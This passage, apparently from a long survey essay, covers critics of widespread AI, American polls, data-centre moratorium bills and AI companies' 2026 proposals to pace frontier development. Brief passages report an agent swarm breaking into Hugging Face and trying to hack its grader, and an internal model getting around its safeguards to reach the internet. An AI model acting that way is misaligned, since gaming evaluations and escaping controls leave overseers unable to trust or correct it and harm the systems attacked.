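The argument about dependence also applies to less powerful systems. A judge who always follows a program's recommendation is not deciding much, even if the program is narrow and passive. Critics can therefore stop claiming that campaigners debate only speed, and object instead that a world full of tool AI gives AI the same place in everyday life, with less capable machines.

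Aguirre's Keep the Future Human offers plenty of evidence for the criticism that such proposals still assume a future full of AI. He imagines AI assistants that act for people in their dealings with companies and officials, AI that checks whether information is true, and AI that settles disputes between large groups. Residents could "talk to a city" through a system that combines the views of millions of them. He expects huge numbers of people to lose their work over a period of years even if superintelligence is banned, and proposes a basic income or something like it. Several of his remedies for harmful AI involve more AI. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration similarly contrasted AI that replaces people with trustworthy AI that amplifies their potential, and both options assume a society full of AI.

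The best defence of tool AI is that people could change their minds about it. A city that regrets using AI in its courts can stop, and a school can go back to books, but people could not vote out a superintelligence. Aguirre also cites economic models in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much. If those models are right, limiting AI's capability would leave most people with work that others need and some power to bargain over how AI enters it. On this view, critics of an AI-filled future should support a ban on superintelligence more than anyone, because it would preserve people's ability to refuse AI.

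I find that defence convincing against superintelligence, but it does not show that people would be free to refuse the tools.

Aguirre describes individuals who must negotiate alone with vast companies and bureaucracies that use AI, and he proposes loyal AI assistants as the answer. Someone who declines the assistant still has to face the AI on the other side. Once employers and public offices have reorganised their work around AI and dismissed the people who could do it without AI, going back becomes expensive, even if the law allows it. None of the computing limits in these proposals would protect a person who wants to opt out, though a right to deal with a human being at the bank or the benefits office might.

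## Critics who reject widespread AI, and what the public says it wants (2025–2026)

Some critics want more than a right to opt out, and question whether banks and benefits offices should use AI at all. They would stop its spread through union contracts, professional codes, planning rules or non-cooperation. Many of their reasons would still apply even if engineers solved alignment.

### The charge of hype

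Emily Bender, who helped write DAIR's 2023 statement, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, think companies are selling a false picture of their products. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation. In the blurb, the publisher asks whether AI will take over the world ("no"), whether scientists have made something that thinks for itself ("they wish"), whether it will replace all jobs ("LOL") and whether computers will soon outdo humans at everything ("definitely not").

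Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* reports that Bender and Hanna want "a hard line against wide implementation" because of the harm to the environment, employment and society. They recommend "strategic refusal", which means declining to use chatbots or to supply the data companies train them on. They also recommend ridicule, because people find a claim easier to reject once they have laughed at it.

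HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of the last chapter of Bender and Hanna's book, presents refusal as a collective duty. They place refusal in a tradition that includes feminist organising, Black and Indigenous resistance and the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. They argue that anyone in a position to resist should do so, but many people are not in that position. For example, a tenured professor can ignore a chatbot more safely than a clerk whose manager tracks how often staff use it.

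### Power, whether or not AI works

The AI Now Institute is an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. In its report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that accepting the industry's plans as inevitable would disenfranchise much of the public and devalue skilled work, "whether or not the technology even works well". They are less concerned with whether ChatGPT is useful than with whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society.

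Their argument starts with the few companies that own the data, computers and cloud services that large models need. Newer companies have to rent from them, so competition does little to limit their power. Banks, employers, courts and immigration authorities then use AI on people who often cannot see how a system assessed them, opt out or challenge the result. Shops can use personal data to set a separate price for each customer. In each case, the organisation running the system gains power over the people it is used on.

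Brennan and colleagues see unions as the most promising remedy, since they can bargain over whether an employer uses AI as well as how. They want legislators to ban the most harmful uses and to stop companies from evaluating their own products. They also want research and public investment that are not centred on AI.

However, Brennan and colleagues also use the heading "Another AI is possible", and they describe a better future in which AI supports fair wages and helps keep workers safe. They reject the present industry's AI more firmly than AI in general, and they do not say how much AI their fairer society would contain. The criticism that pause advocates take an AI-filled future for granted therefore applies, in a weaker form, to parts of AI Now's own programme.

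### Writers, teachers and the pope

Workers can refuse AI more easily when their whole profession does so together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes studios disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, so the contract lets individual writers refuse AI but does not keep it out of the industry. It also binds only the companies that signed it.

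Some teachers went further in an open letter in July 2025, refusing the call to adopt generative AI and pledging, among other things, not to mark students' work with it. The American writing scholars Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes had already published a guide to refusing it in writing courses. One reason for such refusals is that students learn to think by writing. Better AI strengthens this reason, because a system that writes an excellent essay leaves the student even less to do.

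In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that in October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them.

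Those limits would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. They would still allow widespread AI, since a hospital or an army could use a great deal of it and leave the final decision to a person. Unlike most of the other critics, Leo looks to international institutions, which he thinks the world needs more than it needs new ethical principles.

### Wide adoption without superintelligence

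*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts an AI-filled future. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades. They are still often grouped with critics who reject widespread AI because they also dismiss both utopia and doom.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve its model in months, but a hospital has to test the product, train staff, settle who is liable for errors and reorganise departments. Factories took roughly forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar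 pace, and more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

They treat slowness mainly as a forecast, so they see no need for a drastic policy to bring it about. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. The essay offers little support to PauseAI or to a teacher who refuses AI.

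### Stopping the buildings

Campaigns against data centres have given opponents of AI something they can vote on. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* lists local objections to the centres: they use scarce water and other resources, pollute, raise electricity bills, draw tax money away from other needs and bring fewer economic benefits than developers promise. People can share these objections without opposing AI itself.

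Local governments usually begin with a short halt. According to AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*, Coweta County, Georgia, stopped new data centres for 180 days, and Prince George's County, Maryland, did so for six months. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500. Barnett had warned that a pause on AI could become a permanent ban. Groton's moratorium on data centres did lead to one, though the ban exempts some buildings that the moratorium covered.

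In a guide for local campaigns, Local Progress (2026) recommends pushing for a ban from the start where the law and local politics allow it. It describes a moratorium as "a means to buy time, not a necessary first step".

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national version in March 2026. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", without defining the phrase. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each. These physical criteria would make it harder for owners to avoid the ban by calling a data centre something else.

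The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on several subjects and expressly lifted it. Under these laws, federal officials would have to approve AI products before release and check that they do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to share the industry's wealth with the public and prevent AI from displacing workers. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

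The sponsors gave both kinds of reason for the bill. Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was targeting data centres to slow the technology itself and give Congress time to debate safeguards. The sponsors call the bill a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and the bill quotes the 2023 pause letter and the statement on superintelligence. When the House version followed in June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) put surveillance by immigration officers and sexual deepfakes first.

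The bill works quite differently from a pause on training, as a comparison with PauseAI's proposal shows.

| | Data-centre moratorium | PauseAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training general AI systems above set limits |
| What continues | Training and using any model in existing centres | Using existing AI and developing narrow systems |
| When it ends | Congress has passed laws on safety, jobs, wealth, energy and local consent | Developers can guarantee safety, under strong democratic control |
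| Other countries | No American hardware for AI at scale without comparable laws | An international agency approves new training runs |

The bill would slow AI by making computing power scarce, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in an existing data centre. Suppose that an H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A 20-megawatt site could then run about 14,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 10^25 operations, PauseAI's limit for a single training run, in about three weeks. Many existing sites are far larger, and better algorithms would let companies get more from the same machines each year.

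In other ways, the bill requires much more than a safety pause does. A proof that AI is safe would not end the moratorium if electricity bills were still rising. Hardly any government could meet the condition about jobs if it were read literally, although a later Congress could repeal the law at any time. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave the bill little chance of advancing in either chamber.

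### Dropping the premise of hype

Some of these critics held that powerful AI was imaginary. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (October 2025), Salvaggio compared a conference on the threats of AGI to a service in someone else's church, full of "unshakable belief in imagined threats". Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI systems often fail "at even basic tasks" in real life, and that no profitable use for them was in sight.

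A year later this was much harder to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

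The mathematics is right whether or not Claude understands it, because the proof checker would have rejected the proof if any of its 17 million lines had contained a wrong step. Bender and her co-authors had compared language models to parrots, but fluency has no effect on whether a proof passes the checker.

AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. That model still fails on most projects, and the publisher of *The AI Con* was right that computers are not better than humans at everything, but "LOL" is no longer an adequate response to the prospect of AI replacing a great many jobs.

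Narayanan and Kapoor have held up better, partly because they made checkable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. That result is barely consistent with their prediction. Their account of slow adoption could also be true despite the models' very fast improvement, because it concerns hospitals and factories more than laboratories.

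AI Now's argument about power is stronger if AI works than if it is mostly hype. A company that owns a system able to do valuable work has more power over its customers, its rivals and the state than one whose product does little. The argument about labour also depends on whether AI works. If it barely does, employers who cut jobs because of it are making a mistake or using it as an excuse, and exposing the hype might stop them. If it works, employers have a sound commercial reason to cut jobs, and workers need bargaining power or legislation, which they won't get by ridiculing AI.

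The argument about choice hardly changes. A proof is easy to trust because a computer can check it, but no such check exists for a decision to refuse someone a loan or deport them. Even a reliable system would leave open whether a person should have the right to a human judge. The environmental argument is weaker than before, because people now have to weigh the water and electricity AI uses against real benefits.

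Critics can accept that AI can do difficult things without joining a campaign against superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how much attention AGI gets when existing models already need governing. The AI Now Institute has changed its position less. In November 2026 it promoted an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She could still be right, since an AI-generated proof in number theory is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, but sceptics can no longer defend that conclusion by saying that machines can't do anything difficult.

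### The danger that refusal leaves in place

Refusing AI can protect people from what it would do in their own school or workplace, but not from a system that someone else builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence built in any country would kill everyone, including a teacher who had never used a chatbot.

Campaigns against data centres already face this problem on a small scale. AI Now describes a developer that met resistance in Memphis and moved its project across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. AI Now therefore recommends state and federal moratoriums as well as local ones. The same reasoning supports an international moratorium, because developers can also move projects across national borders.

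Sanders's bill deals with other countries only through trade. From the day it passed, American officials would have to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The United States would not have such laws at first either, since the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass them. The export ban could slow countries that depend on American hardware, but it would do less to slow a country that makes its own chips, and it doesn't limit what AI systems anyone may train.

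Many critics do not believe in the danger, so they see no gap to fill. Brennan and colleagues argue that companies use talk of an arms race with China to win subsidies and avoid regulation. This may well be true, but it doesn't show what China will build. A better answer is that if enough professions, cities and customers refused AI, investors would have less reason to fund ever larger models. Grace counted this sort of pressure among the ordinary ways to slow a technology. It would work best on companies that need customers and worst on armies.

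A treaty against superintelligence would not give people a right to refuse existing AI. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a stronger model, but an employer could still use an existing one to screen every applicant. Someone who wants protection from both superintelligence and unwanted uses of existing AI needs the treaty and a right to refuse, and the two are compatible.

### What the public says it wants

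Polls can show whether people want AI to develop more slowly, whether they want superintelligence and whether they want more AI in daily life. Campaigners often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. The survey covered 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 27% chose "about right". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

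Because the question is only about speed, people who want no further AI cannot say so. They would presumably answer "too fast", as would someone who wants superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. One Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that he feared an endless train of self-driving lorries and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". An answer about speed would reflect his fear, but not whether he would stop those lorries if he could.

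CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to separating these views. CBS and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. It may be hard for the United States to slow down and stay ahead without an agreement between the two countries. Both polls took place in the month when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to AI risk, so some of the worry may fade.

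The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it published its statement on superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue and chose the wording, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures.

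The 64% also combines supporters of a conditional ban, who might welcome a safe superintelligence, with supporters of a permanent ban, who would reject even a safe one. The figure therefore shows strong opposition to building superintelligence now, but very little about whether people want it eventually.

The best evidence on attitudes to AI in everyday life is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. Asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. But concern did not necessarily mean rejecting AI, and respondents' views depended on the use. About two-thirds wanted AI to play some role in developing medicines, while 73% wanted it to play none in advising people about their faith in God.

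People also judge AI differently when they think about themselves. In a 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). So at least 7% held both views, and probably many more did. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. After the midterm elections that November, AI Now promoted a discussion titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". The poll supports the title's claim about data centres much better than its claim about AI.

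A third of the same respondents saw a high risk of human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The second fear resembles Elmore and De Simone's picture of a domesticated species, and a delay would only postpone that loss. Just 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, so the public does not seem to share the industry's hopes.

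These surveys are all American, and opinion elsewhere may differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose worldwide in 2025.

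## AI companies ask for a slower pace (2026)

In September 2026, most American adults told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, and the heads of several leading AI companies said much the same. Most of these executives had ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 request for a pause, and they still did not want one. They wanted to move more slowly towards an AI-filled future, which they described more warmly than most campaigners for a pause had.

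### From inevitable to too fast

In January, Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI was untenable because others would build it if his company did not. He called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He warned against "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Zvi, who fears extinction, made a version of the claim about effect in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objecting that Amodei was narrowing the range of actions that people would consider.

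Anthropic's position began to shift in June. Quartz reported that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wanted developers and governments to have a way to jointly slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A programmer who distrusts the company recalls in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that its first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. He says Anthropic would never have to keep that pledge because at least one rival would refuse to slow down.

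The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to Business Standard, he no longer thought voluntary commitments and transparency were enough for some risks. He wanted mandatory testing and government powers to restrict dangerous releases.

That summer a public letter called for preparations to pace the frontier, a phrase Amodei later used for his own plan. In July Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown". Anthropic's pledge lacked verification, which a company needs if it will slow down only when its rivals do.

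Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack, which Amodei would cite in September, did little damage. By his account, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would go badly wrong from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

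In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) quotes Coxon's warning that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Indian Express reported that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A few days later, Joe Benton explained why he had recently left one of Anthropic's safety teams. In Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

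Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

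Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, including desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which might require the American government to waive antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit describes four levels of agreement, starting with a ban on uses such as designing biological weapons and ending with restrictions on the pace of development. Amodei thought the earlier levels were more achievable than a global slowdown.

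Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but the direction was correct.

None of them conceded that the 2023 letter had been right. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now finds current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment. His argument is close to Bostrom's 2026 plan to save the delay for later. It partly answers people who wanted a pause for alignment research alone, but it answers the rest of the letter poorly, because the Future of Life Institute also wanted time to create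 regulators and liability rules, work that could have begun without stronger models.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Altman replied indirectly by suggesting an agreement could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance.

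The Chinese objection has some basis in what Amodei wrote. He wanted to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and to tighten controls on the chips that China can buy. If China accepted these terms, it would be agreeing to slow down and to stay behind. Amodei's plan offers China little beyond a lower risk of catastrophe, though that would be enough for a government that believed in the danger. MIRI's draft agreement is more generous to China, with a Chinese veto and inspectors.

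On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to announce an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The accord can't be enforced in court, but Trump called it "morally binding".

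In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. So the government took up a form of Amodei's first step but left out the slower pace that it was supposed to make verifiable. It did move slightly towards his third step by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around the time of Xi's state visit to the United States that month.

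### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what the company would do on its own and what he wanted legislators to require of everyone.

Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January. As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work during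 that time.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

The law he proposed would apply only to companies at the frontier, and it would go much further than Anthropic's own measures:

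- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or to use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
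- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- A model that passed a set threshold of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety.

The last item is the checkpoint system Amodei had outlined in September. He prefers it to caps on computing power like those Aguirre and MIRI proposed, because he thinks companies could get around a cap more easily than a test of how the model behaves. But he leaves the values of the thresholds to an expert agency. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

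Amodei's law and the bill from Sanders and Casar both include a regulator, but only the bill requires a pause until the regulator is running. The bill also bans superintelligence, while under Amodei's law a company that passed every checkpoint could eventually build it.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going on. They say the first test should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

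Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard links the pause to an incident in which an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Indian Express had reported in September that training of GPT-6 Astra stopped for just over two weeks, and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

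OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful. It proposed that developers share a set of standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts this with Amodei's plan, which would settle these decisions by law. OpenAI gave governments no specific role and did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

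### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on intelligence needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used together with other tests, and calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

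perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The measure has some advantages for a regulator. It is a single number, it improves fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power and better methods, and it is harder to fake than quiz answers. OpenAI has agreed to publish its figures over time, which competitors will find useful. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

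Perplexity has serious faults, though, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted two of them. It is hard to compare between companies, because different models divide text into different pieces and a model will do too well on a passage it saw in training. It also misses the gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step, so a company that had reached the limit could keep its perplexity unchanged and still make the model more capable by training it to reason better. Diario TI adds that OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so nobody outside can check them.

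Perplexity is also hard to use for comparing models with people. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, including models that could do very little else. Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another, but no score marks where a model becomes as intelligent as a person, or twice as intelligent. The limit would therefore depend mainly on the other tests, which OpenAI has not specified.

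It is also unclear what would count as growth in human capabilities. If it includes what people can do with AI's help, then every improvement in AI also raises the limit on AI. If it means only people's own abilities, the limit would rise very slowly unless someone enhanced those abilities, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope to do.

### How long six weeks is

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed 48 days later, on 9 November. This is only one interval, and it is between releases rather than the starts of training runs, but it gives some idea of the scale of the delays.

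| Measure | Length | Compared with the 48-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 29% |
| OpenAI's halt in training GPT-6 Astra | a little over two weeks | about a third |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | at least 42 days | at least 88% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 125% to 188% |
| Anthropic's holding back of Mythos, February to June 2026 | about four months | about 250% |

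Anthropic's delay is therefore shorter than the time between two of its recent releases, and much shorter than the months it had already held back Mythos. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei defends six weeks as substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

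That makes the delay expensive for Anthropic, but nine delays of this length would add up to only about one year, and Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. If the other companies carry on, one company's delay also does not postpone the date when somebody builds a dangerous model.

The 14-day wait probably slows things even less. During those two weeks Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. They can use the new model for alignment immediately. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be a real constraint by comparison. If a company otherwise produced a new model every 48 days and did no capabilities research while it waited, a 90-day wait would cut its pace by about two-thirds. The actual cut would be smaller, because older models would remain available and the rule would cover only models that are *much*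 more capable.

"Progress will still seem fast," Amodei wrote in September, and later evidence supports him. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still be moving about 1.8 times as fast as before. Halving its pace would only return it to its speed in autumn 2025, when the Future of Life Institute was already collecting signatures against superintelligence.

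### Who gains from a slowdown

People had accused Anthropic of using safety for profit long before it asked anyone to slow down. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought this made matters worse, because a safety-minded company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to do so.

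By 2026 there was more evidence to support the charge. Anthropic was preparing the largest public share offering on record when Amodei published his first essay, and completed it eleven days before his second. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the programmer points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run, and that no outsider decides when the safety work is finished. In October Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and had named this as a business risk. After the offering, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety, while its commercial models came out on schedule.

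He concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so he believes Anthropic did move something. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but the rise is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the shares that day as the company joined several stock indexes.

The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the request for legislation. A law that slows every company equally keeps the leaders in front, so a leading company could favour it out of self-interest. A company that delays its own training run while its rivals continue gives up part of its lead. The delay is still not strong evidence, because Anthropic used part of it to protect its model weights, and a company that cared only about money would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable property.

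Embedded evaluators could answer the complaint that nobody can see the delay, if they had the access that Amodei promised. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise has been only partly kept. The companies let evaluators in, but because they have intellectual property to hide, they don't give them everything an employee would see.

Amodei accepts much of the criticism. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants the rules to be as binding as those for aircraft and medicines. This is a fair answer to the objection that voluntary delays are not enough. It is a weaker answer to the charge that a common rule would protect the leading companies, though the law he proposes would exempt smaller companies and so would not stop them from catching up to the frontier.

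### Too weak for the danger

Zvi supports nearly everything in Amodei's proposed law but still finds it inadequate. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with Californian law and another that it treats as its real policy. The leading developers all test their models before release, and Zvi doubts that making the tests compulsory would change much unless somebody is prepared to act on a bad result.

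Zvi's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about whether careful work can make the risk small. Amodei believes the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi agrees that carelessness makes things worse, but he sees no argument in the essay that care will be enough for a superintelligence. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Zvi sees no reason to expect the company to notice in time.

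He also wants a plain answer to Scott Alexander's question of whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe AI is possible. A treaty that China kept would remove only the first reason. If the other two are enough for him, he opposes even a pause that everyone observes, and the argument about China matters less to his position than it seems.

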